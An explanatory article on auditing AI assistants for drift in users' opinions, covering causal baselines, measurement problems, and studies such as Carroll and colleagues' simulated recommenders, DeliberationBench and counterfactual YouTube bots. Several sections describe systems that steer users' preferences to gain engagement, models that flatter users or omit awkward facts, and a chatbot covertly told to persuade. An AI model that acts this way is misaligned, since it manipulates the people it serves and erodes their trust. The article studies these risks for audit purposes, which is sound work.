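# Auditing AI assistants for drift in users' opinions and preferences

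## What an audit of opinion drift has to measure

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that uses a large language model to answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on how personalised chatbots affect people over repeated sessions, cites surveys in which around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported daily use. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on Princeton's CITP Blog, reports that estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how pollsters ask.

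A person's opinions may change over months of talking to the same assistant. Part of that change would have happened anyway, for example because prices rose or a friend argued with them. An audit of opinion drift tries to determine how much of the change the assistant caused. A harder question is whether the assistant changed people's opinions by accident or because doing so served a goal its maker had trained it to achieve.

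*Expressed opinion* here means what a person says or chooses when asked, which may differ from what they privately think. *Drift* means any change in a user's expressed opinions or preferences over a period of use, whatever its cause.

### From training target to opinion

A company trains or tunes its assistant to raise some quantity, such as user approval, time spent, return visits or sales. That quantity is the *optimisation target*. It shapes the answers the assistant gives, the product turns those answers into what a particular user sees, and what the user sees may change what the user later says to a pollster:

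optimisation target → assistant's answers → what the user sees → user's expressed opinion

An audit has to measure the two middle items separately because they can differ in practice. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same questions into their own logged-in accounts. They then put those questions to the bare models through an API, the interface that software uses to query a model. When asked to recommend companies, the bare models named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in real accounts. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to *personalisation*, which means adapting answers to an individual through stored memory, past conversations or a profile. Consumer products also have built-in instructions, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

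Developers raise the same point in response to unfavorable audits. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on a nonprofit's tests of seven chatbots with voters' questions. A spokesperson for Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of the testing used the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. Both sides could be right about their own case, so auditors have reason to check the gap between API and product answers for each product and each kind of question.

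Users' opinions can also affect an assistant's answers, because an assistant with memory can use what users have told it earlier. In the CITP Blog audit, ChatGPT's election answers leaned slightly further toward the user's own party when memory was on. So a match between what people believe and what their assistant tells them does not show which came first.

### What auditors can observe

The word "audit" in this sense comes from research on discrimination. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial bias in housing. In audit studies of hiring, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha" and compare how employers treat them. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed similar audits of internet platforms.

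"Auditing Algorithms" opens with the case of SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines owned. Employees noticed that people tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they tuned the ranking to put American's flights there. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. Travel agents still got a working booking tool, which is partly why this kind of bias is hard to spot from a single search.

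Sandvig and colleagues described five types of audit. The right-hand column below applies them to AI assistants.

| Type | What the auditor does | Part of the chain it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the platform's disclosed algorithm | Possibly the target, and the rules behind the answers |
| Noninvasive user audit | Surveys users, or collects records they agree to share | What users see, or remember seeing |
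| Scraping audit | Sends repeated queries without posing as a user | The assistant's answers |
| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users | The answers, and an imitation of what a user sees |
| Crowdsourced or collaborative audit | Recruits people to use the platform as testers | What comes back to a human tester |

"Auditing Algorithms" (Sandvig et al., 2014) describes the crowdsourced design as the most promising, partly because the alternatives of using false accounts or automated queries risked breaking platforms' terms and American computer-misuse law. It rates reading code as less promising because Reddit had published part of its ranking algorithm, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did.

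Current studies of assistants still use these designs. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes 7,500 conversations in which scripted users, identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, asked AI systems the same question. This is a *counterfactual audit*, which compares what a system does with what it would have done had one factor been different. It can show that an assistant treats conservatives and liberals differently, but not whether anyone changed their mind, because scripted users have no opinions of their own. If the auditor has a second language model play the user, that model can state opinions and revise them, but these are also model output rather than a person's views.

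The CITP Blog audit was closer to real use. Its researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states and used a browser extension to ask election questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Comparing the two answers under identical settings gave them a *noise floor*, the amount answers vary when neither the user nor the settings have changed. They recorded participants' politics beforehand, but the outcome they measured was ChatGPT's answers, not participants' later opinions.

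An opinion survey records where people end up but little about what their assistants told them. To measure how an assistant's answers affect opinions, a researcher has to control the answers and then question the people who received them. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, did this with 3,160 participants. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used the same sort of chatbot unmodified, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, which lets researchers compare effects on different scales.) On a yes-or-no version of the policy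 question, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

### Drift, induced shift and steering

The *induced shift* is the part of drift that the system caused:

induced shift = opinion at time T with the system − opinion at time T without it

In an invented example, users of an assistant rate a carbon tax at 50 on a 100-point scale in January and 54 in June. Comparable people who never used the assistant go from 50 to 53. The drift is 4 points, but 3 of those would have happened anyway, so the induced shift is 1 point. A study that followed only the users would attribute all 4 points to the assistant. It could also get the direction of the effect wrong. If the non-users had moved up 6 points, the induced shift would be −2, meaning the assistant made its users' ratings rise less than they otherwise would have.

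*Tailored to you* reports something like this. Over successive sessions, participants came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, by similar amounts in every experimental group. A researcher who had run only one of those groups could easily have attributed the whole change to that group's particular chatbot. Because every group used a chatbot, comparing the groups also does not separate the effect of having a chatbot from the effects of other things that change during a study.

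Nobody can observe one person both with and without the assistant, so an audit has to estimate the assistant's effect by comparing groups, and those groups must be comparable. This is difficult because people choose whether to use an assistant and how much. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues. The randomly assigned chatbot versions had no significant effect on the outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but perhaps people who were already doing badly used it more often. Random assignment removes this problem for whatever researchers assign, but in this trial they did not assign the amount of use.

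An audit also has to define what "without the system" means. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared users' preferences with how those preferences would evolve under a recommender that picked items at random, and called the changes under that recommender "natural preference shifts". A chat assistant has no obvious equivalent, since random answers would be useless. The baseline could instead be no assistant, a search engine, or a plainer assistant, and each gives a different estimate of drift. Kalla used an unmodified chatbot, so the 0.034 SD measures what covert argument added to ordinary chatbot use. If ordinary use also moved opinions, it did so in both groups and cancelled out when they were compared.

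Even a well-run randomised trial can identify only the effect of assigning people to a chatbot, not the effect of having a particular kind of conversation with it, unless the auditor makes further assumptions. This is because participants write half of the conversation themselves. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. A therapist calms it down within a few messages, while an internet troll insults it and the exchange gets steadily nastier. Both were assigned to the "uncivil" group, but the traits that made their conversations different may also affect their opinions. The trial is enough for an auditor who only wants to know what happens when a company gives this assistant to these people, but not for one who wants to know whether flattery or omitted facts caused the change in opinion.

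An average can also hide shifts in opposite directions. Suppose an assistant moves left-leaning users 2 points to the left and an equal number of right-leaning users 2 points to the right. The average induced shift is zero, but the population is more divided. Research reported on the CITP Blog found that answers leaned toward each user's own side, so an audit should score how far each user moves in the direction the assistant's answers to them lean.

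*Steering* is an induced shift that occurs because it serves the optimisation target. Carroll and colleagues explain how this could arise without anyone intending it. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so a system that learns to maximise long-run engagement has an incentive to move users toward them. The 1-point shift on the carbon tax might come from a slant in the training text that does nothing for the company, or from training that favoured the shift because users with that opinion come back more often. Comparing users with non-users would give the same result in both cases. An audit for steering therefore has to test the role of the target itself, for instance by changing the target and checking whether the shift changes with it. Whether a shift is objectionable is a separate question, since an assistant that corrects a false belief also induces a shift.

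### Why opinions are hard to measure

People's answers to the same question can vary even when their opinions haven't changed. Suppose each rating on the 100-point scale includes random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between a person's ratings at two sittings then has a standard deviation of about 14. To have an 80% chance of detecting the invented 1-point shift at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need roughly 3,100 people in each of two groups. Averaging four related questions would reduce that to about 800 per group if their errors are independent. Noise also creates false drift when researchers recruit people for their extreme answers. Some of those answers were extreme by chance, so the group's next answers will look more moderate even if nobody's opinion has changed.

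Asking people for their opinions can affect their later answers. A question about carbon taxes may prompt someone to read about them, or to repeat their earlier answer to stay consistent. Comparing users with non-users who fill in the same questionnaires corrects for most of this effect. It doesn't correct for the effect of a questionnaire that prompts users to ask their assistant about carbon taxes, because non-users have no assistant to ask.

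Participants may also say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Sandvig and colleagues cite survey research in which this pressure produced error rates as high as 50% when researchers compared reported with measured behaviour. The question "Did you vote in the last election?" is a well-known example. A study can reduce the problem by making the expected answer hard to guess. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), every participant talked to a chatbot that represented a partisan group, and the four versions of the task looked the same on the surface. Participants might guess that the study was about polarisation, but they would struggle to guess which answer their version called for. The short-term changes in that experiment did not last to the follow-up, so the choice of T can determine whether a study finds an induced shift.

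Long studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. Of the 1,182 people who completed the first survey, 439 (37.1%) completed the second about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. If people whom the assistant affected strongly are more or less likely to drop out than others, results from the remaining sample will be biased. The study applied a Heckman correction, which models who returns and adjusts the results accordingly, but the correction is reliable only if its assumptions about why people dropped out are sound. Dropout can also bias a randomised trial if one version of the assistant drives away more people than another.

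### When the assistant changes too

Companies update their assistants while studies are running. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes the content that auditors study as "both dynamic and ephemeral". The Princeton researchers found changes within two weeks, when they repeated their pre-election audit between November 11 and 14, as the CITP Blog reported in *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). ChatGPT now named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576. The share of answers to voting-advice questions that cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, fell from 78% before the election to zero afterwards.

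The election had passed in the meantime, and the researchers had put some questions into the past tense, so the cause could be a change in either the product or the questions. Studies of opinions have the same problem. If users' views had shifted over those two weeks, they might have been responding to a constant assistant or to a different one under the same name. An auditor can ask the assistant a fixed set of questions at every survey wave, which at least dates any change in the model. Or an experimenter can keep a custom chatbot unchanged for the whole study, though it may stop resembling what the public uses.

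### A proposal for long-term measurement

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026), a paper by researchers at Google with co-authors from Cornell and Stanford, argues that AI evaluation should address these problems directly. Most safety tests examine one conversation at a time. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring a subject, while the same ten mentions over ten weekly sessions may point to a serious problem, even though the amount of text is similar. The paper proposes treating the assistant as an intervention and measuring its effects on people, whereas much existing work gives personality questionnaires to the model.

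Their list of long-term effects includes "ideological convergence", in which small changes of view add up over many sessions; persuasion spread too thinly across sessions for a test of any single session to catch; and drift in a person's values and goals. They describe three ways to study such effects and recommend combining them.

Randomised trials can isolate a cause, but they usually last only weeks, lose participants, and involve people who know their conversations are being logged. Field studies use real conversations and can cover very many people, but they can't separate the assistant's influence from that of the news, and private companies hold most of the data. Simulated users let researchers study harmful situations without exposing anyone to them, but the simulations become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal risks absent from the training data of the model that simulates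 the users.

Mitchell and colleagues also discuss estimating psychological traits from what users type instead of using questionnaires. They regard such estimates as weak approximations that depend heavily on context, and warn that a trait may be present even if nothing the user types shows it. This seems a serious limit for measuring opinions, since someone who uses an assistant mostly for recipes and spreadsheets may never mention their views on tax.

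The paper is a research agenda and reports no new data. The randomised studies it describes lasted three to twelve weeks and measured things like loneliness, intimacy and dependence, so they provide little evidence on whether small changes of opinion compound. Kalla's experiment, published three months later, tested this more directly and found that eight weeks of covert argument moved people about a tenth as far as one open conversation did. But it covered only one economic policy over two months, and the chatbot's makers had instructed it to persuade. Auditors can investigate whether assistants on the market argue this way by examining their answers, without surveying anyone's opinions.

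## How optimisation can change preferences, and which changes count as harm

Steering that nobody intended becomes possible when some users bring in more reward than others and the training counts reward that arrives weeks later.

In an invented example, a company tunes a news assistant to maximise the number of days people return to it. Users with mild views on a carbon tax return three days a week, and users with strong views return five. Four weeks of alarming stories will turn a user's mild views into strong ones, but the stories are tiresome at first, so the user returns only two days a week until their views have changed.

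| Weeks counted | Visits if the assistant just answers questions | Visits if it sends alarming stories |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 12 | 36 | 48 |

Leaving the user alone scores higher if the training counts visits over one month, but showing the alarming stories scores higher if it counts them over three. Companies that tune recommenders for long-term engagement typically use *reinforcement learning*, which tries out variations in behaviour and makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. It could lead to the alarming stories in the same way that it leads to clearer answers, since both increase the number of visits.

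Carroll and colleagues (2022) suggest why a recommender might get more engagement from some user preferences than from others. More content may be available for those preferences, or a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a neutral one. They also point out that engagement measures don't account for changes in preferences, so a system could completely overwrite someone's tastes and still count as performing well, provided the person stayed engaged.

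### A simulated recommender that moved its users

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users of a recommender, a system that picks items for a feed, and not on real people or with a chatbot. They represented each preference and each item as a direction on a circle, between 0° and 360°. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the user's preference and the item, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposites.

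Users' preferences started near 130°. The researchers made users' choices less random around 80°, and especially around 270°. Users who choose predictably are easier to please, so the recommender could do best with users at 270°, 140° from where they started. Preferences changed according to a rule adapted from economics. At each step, users tended toward preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, and they expected future feeds to contain more of whatever was most common in the current one. Showing a lot of one kind of item could therefore pull users toward it.

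Nobody can directly observe a user's preferences outside a simulation, so the researchers also trained a neural network to estimate them from records of what earlier recommenders had shown and what users had picked. The network predicts a user's next preferences and uses them to predict which item the user will pick from the next selection. Training adjusts it to give higher probability to the picks users actually made. To forecast how a new recommender would affect users, the researchers had it make a selection, used the network to simulate the user's pick, added both to the history, and repeated the process. The method requires an assumption about how preferences determine choices, but the estimates stayed fairly accurate when the researchers deliberately made that assumption somewhat wrong.

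They then defined two kinds of change that they were prepared to trust, which they call "safe shifts". One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift under a random recommender. They trained a penalised recommender to maximise the sum of three scores for the same items:

engagement by current preferences + engagement by initial preferences + engagement by preferences under a random recommender

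Items that suit only a user's altered tastes do badly on the second and third terms, so the recommender loses reward when it moves people away from the trusted shifts. These are the results that Carroll and colleagues report for three of their recommenders, with scores added up over each simulated run:

| Preferences used to score the items that users picked | Looks one step ahead, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
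|---|---|---|---|
| Those the recommender induced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender scores best in the top row, the only row that resembles a company's engagement figures. Judged by users' initial preferences, it scored −0.08, which means the items people eventually chose were, on average, almost unrelated to what they had wanted at the start. The one-step recommender also shifted users' preferences, but by less.

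With the penalty, the score by initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The penalised recommender also did better by users' old preferences than by their current ones. That seems good if the recommender would otherwise have manipulated users, but if they had changed their minds for good reasons, it seems more like the recommender is preventing them from doing so.

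All the scores in the table rely on full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. When the researchers instead trained the recommenders on the neural network's simulated users, the penalty still helped, with a true score by initial preferences of 5.61 with it and −1.24 without. The network's estimates ranked the recommenders in the table correctly, but its estimate for the worst one was too high, at 1.28 by initial preferences when the true score was −0.08. An auditor relying on these estimates would have identified the worst recommender but understated the shift it caused.

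The experiment shows that the incentive can produce large shifts, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose settings in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive. The penalised recommender scored well in the lower two rows partly because its training objective included those scores. Real opinions also depend on beliefs about the world, which the users in this experiment did not have.

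### Why a shorter horizon is not a fix

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states the argument in general terms, treating a person's preferences as part of the environment that the system acts on. It defines influence as a shift in those preferences compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* to influence if every policy that maximises it produces such a shift.

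Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he rates that first step at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, influencing Bob scores −100 over one step and breaks even over two. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them scores higher by influencing him.

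They also prove a result for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way switch between them. If the average reward per step is higher after the switch than the best average available without it, switching is always optimal over a long enough horizon. This is because any reward lost by switching is lost only once, while the extra reward continues to accumulate.

Training a system to optimise only for short-term results rules out slow forms of influence, but the system can still favour clickbait. Clickbait raises engagement now and damages the user's trust in the recommendations later. If the system optimises only one step ahead, its objective leaves out the later loss. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

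Chat assistants raise a slightly different problem. In standard training on human feedback, people read and compare answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Because people rate an answer after it has had its effect on them, it can score higher by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out an awkward fact. Carroll and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of the training method and note that documented flattery by language models is consistent with it, but they did not train a language model to test it.

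### Judging by initial preferences

The mathematics of Bob's case doesn't determine whether the influence is bad. The numbers could be identical if the example were about piano practice instead of conspiracy theories, with Bob hating the first lesson, coming to love playing, and being glad that somebody pushed him. Carroll and colleagues also note that changing the story without changing the model can make the influence seem desirable. So an auditor who has measured an induced shift still needs an outside standard to judge whether it did harm.

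Judging a change by what the person wanted before the system influenced them gives the answer most people would want for Bob, but the wrong answer for piano. Much of education would also count as harm by this standard, since a student who comes to enjoy statistics has moved away from the preferences they enrolled with.

Training a system to serve a user's initial preferences can also be a problem because it can entrench them, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system first learns what he likes, it will keep showing him conspiracy content and draw him back if he loses interest. Asking him again every few months may not help, because by then he might sincerely ask for more of that content. They also give the example of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that maximises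 approval according to his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without its help.

Optimising for people's initial preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry, which turns him into someone who hates being a poet. It then keeps him writing poetry because his earlier self would have approved.

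Initial preferences are still useful in an audit, because an auditor has to measure them to detect drift. Using them is a problem only if the auditor counts every change from them as harm.

### Judging by what a neutral system would have done

A fairer standard might be the preferences people would have reached under a neutral system, such as Carroll and colleagues' random recommender, though random feeds also changed preferences in their 2022 simulation. Users drifted toward 80° with random feeds, while the long-horizon recommender drove them to 270°. The drift toward 80° came from the simulation's rule for how preferences change when people see a bit of everything, which doesn't make 80° a better outcome.

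A neutral baseline also gives no way to recognise improvement beyond what people would have managed alone. A tutoring program or therapy chatbot helps people mainly by influencing them. If preferences must evolve exactly as they would have without the system, the only acceptable policy in most of the 2024 paper's examples is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues tried to fix the idea with a more careful test. A policy passes if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences that the person could come to have. This permits some influence, but in Bob's case every other policy is worse than inaction according to at least one set of preferences, so inaction is again the only policy that passes. They compared eight objectives for systems that can change their users, including the ones above, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious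 to be practical.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that looking for a neutral starting point is a mistake. They cite decades of research suggesting that people form their preferences on the spot. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two give the same information. Their preferences can also change depending on whether researchers ask them to choose, rate or price the options. On this view, any system that organises a conversation shapes what people want, and so does a survey that asks them about it. Kanwal and Tran add that societies deliberately shape preferences, and often approve of doing so, through moral education and anti-smoking campaigns, for example. They criticise the careful test above because it would probably recommend inaction most of the time in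 real settings.

Kanwal and Tran would replace the baseline with limits on how a system may change someone. The system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values, and the person, looking back from the end, should still endorse what happened. Both limits seem too easy to satisfy after successful manipulation. Once Bob is fully converted, he has no inner conflict about conspiracy theories and is happy with how things turned out. Kanwal and Tran also want changes in values to be well grounded in evidence and protected against manipulation, which might exclude his case. But their proposal would then depend mostly on these two conditions, which are harder to define than the first two. Their paper is a theoretical sketch with no data.

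Their objection is stronger against the idea of a neutral ideal than against the use of a comparison group. An experimenter can compare an assistant with a search engine without claiming that search engines leave people's minds untouched. The comparison measures how much the two differ in their effects, which is often what a regulator or a user wants to know, but it doesn't show which group ended up with better opinions.

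### Judging by deliberation

A different approach is to ask how people change their minds when conditions for doing so are good. *Deliberative polling*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, tries to create those conditions. A random sample of citizens answers questions about policy. They then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts, and answer the same questions again.

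In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use the results of deliberative polls as a standard for judging chatbots' influence on opinion. They argue that people who disagree about which way an assistant should move opinion may still agree on a fair process for moving it. If conversations with a chatbot shift opinion in the same direction as deliberation does, that is some evidence that the influence is benign. If the directions differ, someone should find out why.

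The study took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 US participants. The proposals covered twelve topics, half about public policy, such as taxes, voting rules and fossil fuels, and half about chatbots themselves. The study then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

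The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average. Afterwards, about 44% of those participants said their views had changed. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general policy questions and 1.30 points on the questions about AI. These averages ignore direction, so they include the ordinary variation in people's answers.

The main test compared average shifts across proposals. Where deliberation had raised support for a proposal, chatbot conversations tended to raise it too. The association was statistically significant for the general policy questions (p = 0.02) and the AI questions (p = 0.01). It did not appear in the travel group, so merely using a chatbot or answering the questions twice doesn't explain it. The six models' effects on opinion did not differ significantly overall, even though participants liked some models much more than others. This is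 mildly reassuring about any single company, but it also means that comparing an assistant with its rivals could miss a slant they all share.

Unlike deliberation, the chatbot conversations did not reduce polarisation. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the original deliberative polls but was essentially unchanged after chatbot conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion fell by 0.13 points after deliberation and rose by about 0.1 points after chatbot conversations, although that rise was not significantly different from the one in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the cause might be sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, which a stranger with opposing politics is less likely to do. Their data don't confirm this explanation.

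The setting also encouraged deliberation more than ordinary use does. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, participants were told to treat the chat as a chance to explore their own views, and the text box was pre-filled with a message asking the model to be a "discussion partner". The model's only instruction was not to reveal its name or maker. Someone who asks an assistant to help write an angry email about a tax bill hasn't been prompted to explore their views.

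An association across 65 proposals could also hide a problem with one of them. A model might shift opinions in the same direction as deliberation on wind power and voting rules, but in the opposite direction on a question that matters to its developer. Some of the proposals could raise such questions, such as whether chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve their experience without informing them. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large divergence individually, with particular concern for those that would benefit the model's developer.

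Deliberation isn't neutral either, because experts have to decide what goes into the briefing material. If the briefings and the models' training text lean the same way, agreement between them would look like good deliberation when it was a shared bias. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the method comes from Western liberal democracy and that other traditions, such as communitarian or Confucian ones, may not share its idea of desirable influence. Someone who thinks a community's settled view should outweigh an individual's reasoning has little reason to accept the verdict of strangers who deliberated for a weekend.

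The standard also goes out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A model might also sometimes inform people better than the poll did, perhaps by including something the briefings omitted, and it would score lower as a result. The researchers therefore advise against training models to score well on the benchmark.

### Judging by evidence

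Many people's intuition about Bob and the piano student is that one of them learned something. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) try to turn this intuition into a test in *BeliefShift*. They distinguish *revision*, where new evidence changes a user's belief, from *drift*, where the model's repeated nudging changes it. This definition of "drift" is narrower than the usual one.

The benchmark contains 2,400 scripted histories, each following an imaginary user through 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values or products. Some sessions introduce new evidence, while others contain none but include conversation designed to invite a nudge. Human annotators scored the user's beliefs after every session, and seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimated those beliefs from the transcripts.

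One of the measures is simple and fairly sensible:

evidence sensitivity = share of evidence sessions in which the model's estimate changes noticeably − share of no-evidence sessions in which it does

A score of 1 would mean the model's estimate of the user changed only when there was evidence. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the smallest model tested 0.19. All of these models are now old.

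Myakala and colleagues conclude that models which track real changes of mind well tend to be bad at resisting drift, but the drift measure can't support that conclusion. It compares the direction of change estimated by the model with the direction of change in the annotators' scores, and gives a high mark when they differ. If the user's belief stays the same throughout a session, the model gets a perfect mark whatever it estimates. If the belief moves a little, a model that gets the direction exactly right gets a mark close to zero.

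A more basic problem with using the benchmark to audit influence is that its histories are fixed in advance, so the models never talk to the user and can't influence them. The test measures how well the models read a record of someone's changing beliefs. Myakala and colleagues write that their results show models already reinforcing users' identities in practice, but the test included no live users whose identities the models could reinforce.

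The distinction is still useful. An auditor could check whether the people who changed their minds had received new and accurate information, and whether the assistant would still have supplied that information if it had supported the other side. The second check is necessary because evidence can also be used to manipulate people. If an assistant tells users only the true facts that favour one side of the carbon tax debate, they have evidence for each change in their opinion. BeliefShift records only whether evidence is present, so it would class such a change as revision.

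### Choosing a baseline for an audit

An auditor doesn't have to settle on one standard. Carroll and colleagues added up their three scores in 2022 because they weren't sure which was right. Reporting the scores separately is more informative, since readers can see where the standards agree and disagree. Their unpenalised long-horizon recommender did badly when judged by users' initial preferences and by their preferences under random feeds, so a reader who rejects one of those baselines still has a reason to worry. A good maths tutor would fail if judged by students' initial preferences, but might pass a standard based on evidence and deliberation.

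It would also help to ask people beforehand which changes they would welcome. Someone might want an assistant to make them more patient with opposing views but not more partisan. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models of influence should let people express such preferences about their own preferences. Their example of Alice shows why that won't settle every case. She asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. Both instructions are clear, but the assistant can't follow both.

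## Audits with simulated users

Whatever standard an auditor uses to judge influence, the audit also needs a record of how the system treats different kinds of people. Simulating users is the cheapest way to get one.

### Building the users

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant answers a question about a carbon tax differently depending on the user's politics. The auditor opens two new accounts with the same age, location and settings. Over a week, the auditor uses one account to chat about cycling and melting glaciers, and the other to chat about fuel prices and government waste. The auditor then starts a new conversation on each account and asks the carbon tax question in the same words. Someone who doesn't know which account an answer came from scores it from −3 (against the tax) to +3 (in favour). This is a counterfactual audit in which only the user's history varies.

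Asking once isn't enough because of the noise floor. If the scores of repeated answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap between two averages of 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.32 points, so a gap of 0.6 could still be chance. With 100 answers from each side, the standard error falls to 0.14, and the same gap would be clear. Spreading the questions over many accounts is also better than asking one account 100 times, because a single account may have stored some detail unrelated to politics that affects its answers.

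Auditors can match their simulated users closely. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots (programs that operate accounts), each with a new Google account and its own phone number. Every bot posed as a man between 30 and 40 with a common American name. The bots were divided into six political groups of 60, which differed in the videos they watched. Because the bots were so closely matched, the results may not hold for women or for anyone over 40.

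A history can also reveal traits other than politics. The account that complains about fuel prices may seem to belong to someone who drives for a living, and an answer about the tax's effect on drivers would suit any driver, whatever their politics. To attribute a difference in answers to politics, an auditor has to vary the politics and as little else as possible, for example by using two histories that are identical except for one sentence, which is reversed in the second.

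### Replaying real viewers on YouTube

Researchers developed much of this method on recommendation feeds before chatbots were common. In some early audits of YouTube, bots clicked on whatever the site recommended and recorded the videos they reached. Even when those videos were partisan, the audits couldn't show that the algorithm had made viewing more partisan, because a real person with the same history might have watched even more partisan videos without any recommendations. In that case, the algorithm would have had a moderating effect.

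For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues took sequences of 120 YouTube videos that people had watched from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. They used 125 of these sequences, 32 from people who watched almost only centrist news and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right news. Such heavy far-right viewing accounted for about 1% of all the sequences, so it would be hard to recruit enough of these viewers for a survey.

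Four bots replayed each sequence. For the first 60 videos they all watched exactly what the real person had watched, so YouTube had the same information about each of them. Then they split up:

- The control bot carried on with the real person's next 60 videos.
- The "up next" bot always took the top recommendation in the sidebar.
- The random sidebar bot picked from the top 30 recommendations there.
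- The random homepage bot picked from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, with zero as the centre, and subtracted:

user's choice = partisanship of what the real person watched − partisanship of what the recommendation-following bot watched

One standard deviation on this scale is 0.08, and the researchers labelled anything more than two standard deviations to the right as far right. If a real person's videos averaged 0.15 and the "up next" bot's averaged 0.09, the method would attribute the 0.06 difference to the person's own choices.

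For centrist viewers, the four bots watched similar videos. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had, and the gap grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. In a regression that accounted for that history, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the "up next" bot, 0.016 for the random sidebar bot and 0.047 for the random homepage bot. The gap barely changed between the first recommended video and the sixtieth, so the bots were not gradually moving toward more extreme videos. The results were much the same for far-left viewers, and for bots that subscribed to their favourite channels.

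The researchers also looked at people who had watched a short burst of far-right videos just before the bots split up. Earlier research had found that such bursts predict more partisan viewing later, but couldn't determine whether the person or the algorithm was responsible. After most bursts of two to four videos, real people went on to watch more partisan content than the bots did, which suggests the burst reflected a change in the person's interests.

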